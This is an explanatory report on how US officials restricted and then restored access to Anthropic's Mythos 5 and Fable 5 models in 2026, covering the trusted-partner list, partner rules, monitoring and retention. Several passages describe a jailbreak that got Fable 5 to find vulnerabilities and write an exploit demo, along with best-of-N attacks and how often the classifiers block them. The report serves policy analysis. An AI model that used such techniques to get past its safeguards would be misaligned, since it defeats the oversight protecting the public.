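WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* (2026) identified SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, as the telecoms company that had worried officials. SK Telecom had joined Glasswing in the June expansion. According to WIRED's sources, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access shortly afterwards, and Anthropic did so at once. Officials did not threaten export controls at that stage.

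SK Telecom currently does a very small amount of business in China, although it told a Korean newspaper that it had no ties to the country. WIRED found that it earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there. It also still held a roughly $17 million investment in a joint venture it formed in 2004 with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier. In 2009, it sold its stake of about 6.6% in China Unicom's Hong Kong-listed unit.

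SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, has larger connections to China, through affiliates with extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. Tom's Hardware concluded that the parent was the source of the security concern. If so, officials were judging a partner by its whole corporate group. Many large American companies would fail that standard too, since they sell far more in China than SK Telecom does. Officials have not explained their reasoning. They may have had intelligence that they did not share, or they may have trusted American companies to keep their Chinese operations away from the model.

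Officials objected to SK Telecom even though Anthropic knew the company well. SK Telecom had invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023 and had worked with it on an AI model for telecoms companies. Two other Korean organisations, Samsung Electronics and the government's Korea Internet and Security Agency, were also in Glasswing, and WIRED reported no similar request about them.

It is uncertain how much the dispute contributed to the June 12 order. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the dispute added to the alarm over Amazon's jailbreak and helped convince the White House that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the technology. A person close to Anthropic said the company regarded the two issues as separate. Lutnick's decision two weeks later to approve only American organisations is consistent with continuing worry about foreign partners, though he did not give that reason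 in any published passage.

Annex A gave legal force to influence that officials already had over the membership. The White House had previously gotten SK Telecom removed just by requesting it. Even earlier, the government had opposed giving Mythos to more companies because of a shortage of computing power, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

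### The G7 proposal

Allied governments had sought trusted-partner status before Annex A existed. At the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains, France, which opened three days after the June 12 order, leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban on foreigners. Diplomats told Reuters that several delegates raised the idea with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

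If the United States had trusted France as a country, the French government could perhaps have decided which banks and hospitals received the model. Washington would have kept that choice if it had trusted companies one at a time. The published accounts do not show which approach the leaders preferred.

The allies argued that access would help them build stronger defences against rivals such as China, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. A White House official replied that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model. On 17 June, French President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress in the coming weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

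Nine days later, Lutnick used the same phrase for a list of American organisations. At the summit, "trusted partner" had referred to foreigners who might be exempted from the ban, but Lutnick's letter covered them only as employees. He had heard the allies' case in person, so he was unlikely to have overlooked them. He may have wanted to start with organisations that American authorities could supervise most easily, or the G7 talks may have been moving more slowly than those with Anthropic.

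### OpenAI's 20 partners

On the day of the letter, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group that it also called trusted partners. The White House's cyber and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

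OpenAI's group of partners had 20 members, according to Quartz (2026), and Amazon's Bedrock platform was one way for them to access the models. OpenAI did not publish their names, according to another Quartz report (2026). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI chose them and only informed officials. The memo is stronger evidence of how the process worked than the carefully worded launch announcement.

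OpenAI published more about how organisations got access than Anthropic or the Commerce Department did. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* says that the company invited organisations that already had an OpenAI account representative, and that there was no public application or waiting list. Organisations in its separate programme for security professionals did not qualify automatically. These conditions for an invitation do not explain why OpenAI or the government preferred one eligible customer to another.

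The release of GPT-5.6 followed the sequence in Trump's executive order more closely than that of Mythos 5 had. OpenAI first showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities, then released the models to selected partners, and intended to open them to everyone afterwards. Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 to its partners when the government intervened, and never planned to offer it to the public.

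Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic. OpenAI could have refused them without breaking any published order, whereas Anthropic risked penalties if it supplied an unlisted foreign organisation. Still, OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's models offline, so a White House request would have been hard to refuse. OpenAI said it accepted the limits as the best route to a wider release within weeks, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on its developer forum, gave 9 July as the date for that release.

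### Agencies that used a blacklisted supplier

The approved list included government agencies, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, a status meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. The Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When the export controls followed in June, Axios observed that one department now considered Anthropic too dangerous for the government to use, while another thought foreigners' access to its models was too dangerous.

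There were two designations under different laws. Anthropic (2026) said in a court filing that a federal court in California had blocked one on 26 March and that it was challenging the other in Washington. The appeals court there refused on 8 April to suspend that designation and heard arguments on 19 May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At least one designation was therefore probably still in force when Lutnick approved the agencies' access.

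The blacklisting had not stopped the government from using Anthropic's models. In April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing how to bring Mythos Preview into federal agencies, some of which wanted to use it to check their defences. Later that month, Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that agencies including the Pentagon could still use the company's models during the court fight. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos. Chatham House adds that Anthropic's engineers reportedly helped the NSA use the model in operations against adversaries.

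The two departments were also judging different things. The Pentagon's designation concerned whether the military could depend on Anthropic as a supplier. Lutnick had to decide whether particular users would keep the model from reaching others, and he could trust an agency to do that without trusting Anthropic. The two positions were therefore compatible, but an agency deciding whether to rely on Mythos 5 still had to deal with both. It also faced a 5 June directive that, according to Chatham House, required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Published reports do not name the agencies Lutnick approved, so it is unclear whether they included the NSA or any other part of the Pentagon.

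## Safeguards, commitments and monitoring

Lutnick based the approval on "appropriate safeguards", which the published passages of his letter do not describe. He may have meant promises from Anthropic, rules for the organisations using Mythos 5, government monitoring of that use, or some combination. None of these replaces the others. If Anthropic promised to show officials its next model early, that would not restrict what a listed bank does with Mythos 5. If the bank agreed to use the model only for defence, officials would still need a way to check that it did.

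### The negotiations

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the government first contacted the company on 12 June, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters in a report carried by iTnews. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. According to Axios, the administration believed the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning.

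On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. No one has reported whether the letter affected the talks. Anthropic later wrote that it had spent the two weeks reviewing Amazon's report and evidence with the government and Amazon, so at least part of the negotiation concerned the jailbreak.

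Tom Brown probably led the talks for Anthropic while Amodei stayed in the background. Brown is the only senior executive in the talks whom Wingrove and Metz name, though their sources did not call him the leader.

Neither Axios nor Bloomberg could find out what had satisfied the government. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, said only that the department had "worked diligently" for two weeks to protect both security and American leadership in AI.

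The published parts of the letter mention only one promise by Anthropic, to work on "protocols and standards and releases". This may refer to a formal policy framework for handling national security concerns before a model's release, which a source told Axios that Anthropic and officials were discussing. Lutnick's loose wording would fit an agreement to keep working on that framework better than a set of finished measures. If the promise does refer to the framework, it was mostly about future models and had little to do with how partners would use Mythos 5 the following week.

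### The four commitments of 30 June

Anthropic gave a fuller list of promises on 30 June, in the post announcing Fable 5's return.

| Subject | What Anthropic promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Government partners can test major new models and their safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them | Which agencies, for how long, and what follows from a bad result |
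| Jailbreaks and misuse | Quick notice of significant findings, new safeguards for officials to test, and threat reports before publication | A deadline for giving notice |
| Joint research | Dedicated teams, safety expertise and a "significant compute allocation" | How many staff and how much computing power |
| Industry standard | Work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation | What the standard would require and when |

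Anthropic wrote that these commitments reflected both existing work and new proposals, but did not say which parts were new. Early access was at least partly existing work, since the company had said on 12 June that the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Reuters' source close to Anthropic said the government had also approved the release, though no official has publicly confirmed this. If the source is right, testing beforehand did not prevent a shutdown three days after launch. More testing would help only if the two sides also agreed on how to respond to flaws found later.

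Anthropic tried to fill that gap with a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone else could obtain the technique

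A prompt that unlocks one routine task that older models already perform would score low on the first two. A widely known prompt that unlocks every kind of attack would score high on all four. Anthropic placed Amazon's finding near the bottom of this range. Officials had acted as if it were much more serious, and on 12 June the two sides had no common measure for debating its severity.

Anthropic published the commitments four days after the approval of Mythos 5, and there is no public evidence that they were conditions of it. They overlap with the promise in the 26 June letter, since early testing concerns releases and the fourth commitment concerns standards. Anthropic may have agreed to them before 26 June and announced them later, or worked them out over the following days while negotiating the return of Fable 5. The link with the 30 June letter is somewhat stronger, because Lutnick withdrew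 the controls on the day Anthropic published its list and reserved the right to act if the company broke "its commitments", though no published passage shows that he meant these four.

None of the four covers who may use Mythos 5, how a partner must protect its accounts, or what happens if a partner lets an outsider gain access. If officials wanted assurances on those points before 26 June, Anthropic must have given them in some other form.

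### Rules for partners

Anthropic has described the conditions of Glasswing access in its announcements and help pages, but the agreements that partners signed do not appear to be public. The basic rule is that partners use the model for defensive cybersecurity. On 2 June Anthropic gave examples, including writing patches, checking software before release, detecting threats, rewriting old programs in safer languages, and penetration testing, in which a security team simulates an attack to see how an intruder might get in.

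The defensive rule is hard to enforce by looking at requests alone, because a bank running a penetration test on its own payment system may use the same commands as a criminal. Anthropic therefore has to rely heavily on its choice of partners.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report it published with the two models, describes the users of Mythos 5 as "vetted partners" that defend critical software infrastructure. Anthropic has not published the security requirements that new members had to meet, so it is unclear whether they include, for example, background checks on staff or a separate network for running the model. By 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) was calling these requirements "strict security control requirements", which may or may not mean the company had tightened them.

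The vetting matters because an approved user gets the model's full hacking ability. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity tests in its system card with the safeguards off and wrote that the results reflect the capabilities these users have. In one test, Mythos 5 had to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. It succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback.

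Anthropic also monitors how partners use the model, apparently without blocking them. *Section 3*, a summary of part of the system card for Mythos Preview, explains how this worked for that earlier model. Classifiers looked for prohibited uses such as building a computer worm, high-risk uses such as writing exploits, and common security tasks such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic let flagged exchanges proceed because it had limited the model to trusted defenders.

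The clearest evidence for Mythos 5 is *Covered Models*, Anthropic's help page on the models to which it applies extra rules. Anthropic's term is separate from Lutnick's, although both covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. According to the page, automated systems check stored conversations for harmful content by default, so Anthropic could discover a partner's misuse afterwards. It would still have to tell misuse from ordinary work, which is difficult when a customer's job includes writing exploits.

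### Sharing what the model finds

Until May, partners had generally kept their findings inside the programme. That month, while they were still using Mythos Preview, Anthropic told them they could disclose their membership and, at their own discretion, share findings, best practices, tools and code, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026), a Reuters report.

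American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* describes the change as the end of a nondisclosure agreement. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA", but that partners had asked for confidentiality and their agreements provided it. Either way, partners could now warn outsiders. For example, JPMorganChase, the only bank among the programme's named launch partners, could tell a small regional bank about a flaw in software they both used. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, had urged Anthropic to allow this, arguing that a large organisation with access should be free to alert smaller hospitals or utilities that run the same systems.

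Quartz (2026) reported that partners could also share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure norms. Under those norms, whoever finds a flaw usually tells the software's maintainer first and allows time for a fix before publishing details.

The same permission probably covered Mythos 5, which partners received as an upgrade within the same programme, although no source confirms this. If it did, an organisation that was not in Annex A could benefit from the model's work without using the model. This carried some risk, because a working exploit is also code, and Anthropic largely let each partner judge what was safe to pass on.

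### Thirty days of stored conversations

Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule applied to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic required 30-day retention "for all traffic on Mythos-class models" and named both, though its 12 June statement mentioned the rule only in connection with Fable 5. The rule also covered customers who used the models through another company's cloud service. It therefore applied to partners that regained access to Mythos 5 after 26 June.

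Some business customers had used Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. This option was not available for these two models. That was a drawback for security teams, whose prompts might contain private source code or describe an unpatched flaw.

Anthropic wanted the records because some attacks show up only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one works. Each version may look harmless unless it is seen with the others. A spying campaign split into small technical questions could also be detected by looking at the requests together.

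By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep the data longer. It promised not to train models on the data. For customers who use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the data stays with that provider.

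These records would help Anthropic investigate a partner's account, but they offer limited protection against diversion. If someone borrowed an engineer's login and the partner noticed six weeks later, the conversations would normally have been deleted unless a system had already flagged them. The records also don't show who received the model's output afterwards.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company reversed the rule less than three months after the June launch, following complaints from business customers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price* says the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is supposed to combine safety monitoring with the privacy of zero retention. CX Today's headline covers both models, but Anthropic's help page mentions zero retention only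 for some organisations using Fable, not for Mythos.

### What the government could see

The published passages of the 26 June letter do not require Anthropic or its partners to report on how they use Mythos 5, undergo audits or admit inspectors. Axios, Semafor and Bloomberg, which all saw the letter, mention no such requirement. None is publicly known, though an unpublished passage or a separate agreement could contain one.

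Officials could still act on what they learned by other means. They had persuaded Anthropic to remove SK Telecom from Glasswing before any export control existed, and after 26 June Lutnick could take an organisation off the list at any time. The possibility of removal gave Anthropic and its partners a reason to be careful, but it did not let officials see what an engineer at a listed bank, for example, was asking the model to do.

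On 30 June, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, which is the closest thing to a reporting duty. Anthropic does the monitoring itself and reports what it considers important. If a partner's employee used Mythos 5 to break into a competitor's network, Anthropic would probably have to tell officials, provided its own systems detected the activity. The promise does not give officials access to partners' conversations or mention regular reports on each partner.

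Anthropic also agreed to join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which President Trump's 2 June order had established for government agencies. Officials could then learn which flaws the model was finding, though it is unclear whether Anthropic would submit its partners' discoveries or only its own. That information would help officials protect their systems but would not show whether a listed company had kept its access secure.

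Government agencies on the list raise the opposite problem, because Anthropic may see too little of how they use the model. In its system card, the company acknowledged "limited visibility into government use" of its models when discussing the risk that a model might itself behave harmfully inside a government. The same lack of visibility could make misuse by officials harder to detect. Anthropic's published retention rules contain no general exemption for agencies, and no report indicates whether the listed agencies negotiated one.

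### Why the less restricted model came back first

Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick released Mythos 5 first, which had no cybersecurity block. An official told Axios on 12 June that another company had claimed to jailbreak "Mythos", probably meaning the technology that both models share. Officials told Anthropic that the problem was with Fable 5, and Anthropic says Amazon's report was also about Fable 5.

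The order of release makes sense if the main safeguard for Mythos 5 was control over who used it. Lutnick's wording supports this. In both letters he described the danger as diversion to the wrong users, and on 26 June he found the safeguards appropriate only for particular partners.

This reading also explains why a jailbreak mattered for Fable 5 but not for Mythos 5. A foreign intelligence officer could open a Fable 5 account under a false name and try to jailbreak the model. Classifiers were therefore the model's main protection against diversion, and Anthropic trained a new one before Fable 5 returned. With Mythos 5, the officer would first have to obtain a partner's access and would then have little need for a jailbreak.

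However, Anthropic was already choosing the users of Mythos 5 on 12 June, but that was evidently not enough for Lutnick, who restricted it anyway. The most visible change over the next two weeks was that the government approved the names itself. The dispute over SK Telecom had given officials reason to want this, but they may not have followed a consistent rule. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, had also received Mythos access, and does not mention a request to remove it.

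A list of approved organisations also leaves each of them to decide which staff can be trusted with the model, and outsiders can still gain access. Quartz (2026) reports that a small group did so without permission on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic investigated and concluded that the breach had not spread beyond a third-party vendor's systems. Better vetting of partners might not have prevented the breach, which is a reason to think Lutnick's "safeguards" included security requirements or monitoring as well as the list.

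Other factors may have affected the timing. Defenders had lost a tool they were using, and restoring it to about 100 organisations was a smaller step than reopening Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 may also have needed more time because Anthropic had to build and test the new classifier. These explanations are compatible with control over users, but they explain the delay to Fable 5 better than they explain Lutnick's willingness to release Mythos 5 without a block. Control over users best explains that willingness, but this is an inference. Axios reported that the department had evaluated diversion risks for both models, and Lutnick did not say in any published passage that the choice of partners was the safeguard.

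Anthropic used similar reasoning when it widened access in August. It wrote that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model, and that the danger is much lower if a product returns only a patch or a security alert. The partners approved in June had direct access, so the protection that Anthropic could later build into a product depended instead on their trustworthiness.

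## How trusted-partner access differed from general availability

A model is generally available when any customer who accepts the provider's ordinary terms can use it, without the provider or a government choosing customers one by one. Fable 5 met that definition from 1 July, when Anthropic reopened it to users worldwide on its website, coding tools and developer platform. By contrast, Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only to organisations it had selected.

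General availability does not give customers everything a model can do. Fable 5's classifiers still blocked the dentist from using its hacking skills, and Anthropic stored her conversations for 30 days. She also had to pay. Until 7 July, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly usage allowance on Fable 5, and after that they needed extra credits. But these limits applied to every customer on the same terms.

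| Access | Who chose the users | Foreigners | Safeguards | Who could withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, 26–30 June | Lutnick, through Annex A | Only as employees of listed organisations or of Anthropic | No cybersecurity block; defensive use only, monitoring, 30-day retention | Lutnick or Anthropic |
| Fable 5 from 1 July | Nobody; open to any customer | Yes, worldwide | Classifiers, including a new one; 30-day retention | Anthropic, or the Commerce Department by restoring controls |
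| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, with some government involvement | Yes, with members in more than 15 countries | Defensive use only; monitoring without blocking | Anthropic, at least once at the government's request |
| Mythos 5 after 30 June | Anthropic, in coordination with the government | No licence needed, but apparently only US organisations at first | Same as 26–30 June | Anthropic, or the Commerce Department by restoring controls |

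The Commerce Department has only indirect power over Americans' access to Fable 5, because an export control covers only foreign users. Americans would lose the model again only if Anthropic shut it off for everyone, as it did in June.

### Mythos Preview during the shutdown

Lutnick's order of 12 June named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Glasswing members in the US and overseas could keep using Mythos Preview throughout the shutdown.

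They may have included foreign public bodies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access to Mythos Preview in the June expansion. If that is right, the order did not take Mythos Preview away from them, so the access that Chatham House says the EU lost may have been to Mythos 5.

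According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Partners probably found most of these with Mythos Preview, the older model, since few had Mythos 5 and it was offline for two weeks of that period. The count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), a single analyst at one partner, the consultancy Booz Allen, used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days. Booz Allen said the job would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

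A foreign intelligence service would presumably have wanted this model too, but in the published passages of his letters, Lutnick does not explain why he left it out. Officials may have thought the new models were considerably more dangerous, or they may have drafted the order quickly after a warning about Fable 5 and named only the two models Anthropic had released that week.

### What changed before Fable 5 returned

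Fable 5 could legally return once Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, but in practice Anthropic also had to deal with the jailbreak that Amazon had reported.

Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively old model.

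On these results, the jailbreak gave an attacker only help that was already available elsewhere, and someone in China could have got the same help from a Chinese model. That is a good argument against treating the finding as an emergency, but a weaker one that the safeguards were sound, because the jailbreak still got past them. Anthropic replied that the technique had not exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos-level models, but it did not publish the tests behind that conclusion or say how much prompting the weaker models had needed.

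Anthropic's view of the finding as minor also depends on how it sets its classifiers. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that an imperfect jailbreak would be more likely to unlock something harmless. It is most concerned about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

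The Amazon finding only partly fits within the safety margin. The jailbreak made it possible to find vulnerabilities, which is Anthropic's own example of an ambiguous request, but writing a working demonstration goes further. Anthropic still called it a borderline case involving "routine defensive cybersecurity work". An official looking at the same output could reasonably have paid more attention to the exploit.

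Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique, which officials had seen, in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws in Anthropic's retests. Someone using the technique may therefore still get most of the same information, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop them.

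The 99% figure measures performance against a known technique, so it is weak evidence of performance against new ones. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days partly to detect repeated attempts. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit new jailbreaks. It began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

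For ordinary users, the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so a programmer fixing a crash might unexpectedly get an answer from the weaker model. Anthropic later reduced the problem. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as the previous model's.

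Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI-testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of CAISI's opinion, and Anthropic gave no test results with it. If the summary is accurate, part of the department thought highly of safeguards that Lutnick had, in effect, treated as inadequate on 12 June. The two judgements could still be compatible, because CAISI may have formed its view during the two weeks of talks, and safeguards can be the best in the industry and still not satisfy officials worried about foreign military intelligence.

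### The letter of 30 June

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Reuters saw his letter, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gave its main points. Lutnick said he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
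- report malicious activity to the government

The department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

In the quoted part of his 26 June letter, Lutnick mentioned cooperation only on the models already under his order. Anthropic's promise four days later went further, covering unreleased models that no order restricted. The duty to report malicious activity also strengthens the similar promise that Anthropic published that day, because Lutnick could cite a failure to report as a reason to bring the controls back.

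None of the three commitments, as Sobhan describes them, concerns who may use Mythos 5. The trusted-partner list in Annex A set out exceptions to a licence requirement, so it had legal force for four days, until Lutnick withdrew the requirement.

Officials still saw risks in such models when Lutnick lifted the controls. That day, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

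### Who was limiting Mythos 5 in July

Mythos 5 stayed restricted after the licence requirement ended. On 29 June, for example, Anthropic would have broken the order by giving a Danish electricity grid operator access, and could have faced penalties. By 2 July, Lutnick had withdrawn the order, so Anthropic could have given the operator access without breaching it.

Anthropic might still have refused because it doubted the operator's security. That would have been the company's own limit, which it could relax at any time. Or it might have been satisfied with the operator but waited because officials had not yet agreed. Nobody could have fined Anthropic for ignoring this informal understanding, but the Commerce Department could have responded by restoring the controls.

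Anthropic had its own reasons to limit access. On 2 June, ten days before the order, it wrote that releasing such a model widely would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It also had a commercial reason to choose its customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a way for AI companies to control their best hacking models and still make money from them.

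The main evidence for an informal understanding is that Anthropic was still coordinating access with the government for some Glasswing members on 30 June. The company had already vetted these organisations and evidently wanted them to have the model, so its own standards do not easily explain the delay. More likely, it was waiting for officials to agree, or at least did not want to surprise them so soon after the shutdown.

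LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that Anthropic already planned at launch, before the order, to widen access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government. The coordination in July therefore does not prove that the settlement had a secret condition. But going ahead without agreement had become riskier, because Anthropic now knew that officials were prepared to restrict a model within days of its release.

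The return of both models restored the situation from before the order for users of Fable 5, but not yet for Glasswing members still waiting for Mythos 5. Bove nonetheless wrote that it had effectively restored the earlier situation.

### From July to the new application programme

Anthropic first widened the use of Mythos 5 by building it into a product. On 21 August, Anthropic announced that the model was available in its code-scanning tool, Claude Security, and would soon be available in its partners' security tools. Claude Security was in public beta for customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. Customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and report its findings, but could not give the model instructions directly. This let many more companies benefit from Mythos 5 without becoming trusted partners.

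Anthropic kept direct access narrow when it released the next version, Mythos 5.1, limiting it to "a small set of vetted organizations", according to the announcements on its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These organisations were all American, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR. The post is a secondary source, but it is consistent with what Anthropic had said about US organisations in June. If it is correct, foreign organisations could not apply for the latest Mythos model until more than three months after the legal barrier was removed.

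On 6 October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given security professionals versions of Opus and Sonnet with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explained that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and that defenders need a way around those blocks. The new programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The details below come from Anthropic's current help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

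| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

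Applicants can now read the criteria in advance, which companies hoping to join Annex A could not. A penetration-testing firm, for instance, can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. If Anthropic turns the firm down, it can apply again after seven days.

Unlike the June list of about 100 organisations, the programme is also open to individuals. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can apply for Defense Access by describing their work and showing a government identity document, and may have to take a selfie. If Anthropic approves, the researcher gets a newer Mythos model than the one Lutnick had reserved for those organisations. This is still not general availability, because Anthropic checks all applicants and can reject them.

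Anthropic placed more restrictions on the use of Mythos as it widened access. In June, trusted partners used Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity block, whereas Anthropic now adjusts the safeguards to each access tier. An independent researcher, for example, can use Mythos to analyse malware but not to develop exploits. What a user could do in June depended largely on whether they had Mythos or Fable, but since October two people using the same Mythos model may face different blocks.

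Anthropic has also published the security measures it expects. Organisations in the Red Team and Specialized tiers must confirm, among other things, that they run background checks, use devices they control and restrict outgoing network connections. They attest to these measures themselves, so Anthropic still depends partly on their word. Anthropic had described the organisations approved in June as operators of critical infrastructure, but running such infrastructure no longer qualifies an applicant for the highest tier. Anthropic believes most such operators need only Defense Access.

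A security firm that wants to use Mythos for its clients needs separate approval. It can offer a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work, such as a report or a patch. Under Defense Access, it can also apply to offer a defensive product that clients use themselves, as long as those clients cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

### Mythos 5.2 and foreign applicants

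Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. As in June, they are the same model with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable was available to all users and that organisations could apply for Mythos through the cybersecurity programme or a separate one for life sciences. This gave biomedical researchers their own route to Mythos, which had returned in June only as a tool for cyber defence. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

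*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the public version, lists the company's subscription plans and the three large cloud services as ways to get the model. It directs people whose legitimate work runs into the safeguards to the verification programmes. Both public and trusted-partner customers are subject to 30-day data retention by default. Some customers with an existing exemption can keep it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic notes that this applies to eligible members of the cybersecurity programme.

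On 30 November, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for government work. Agencies had to apply to Anthropic for access, whereas in June the Commerce Department had decided which agencies could use Mythos 5.

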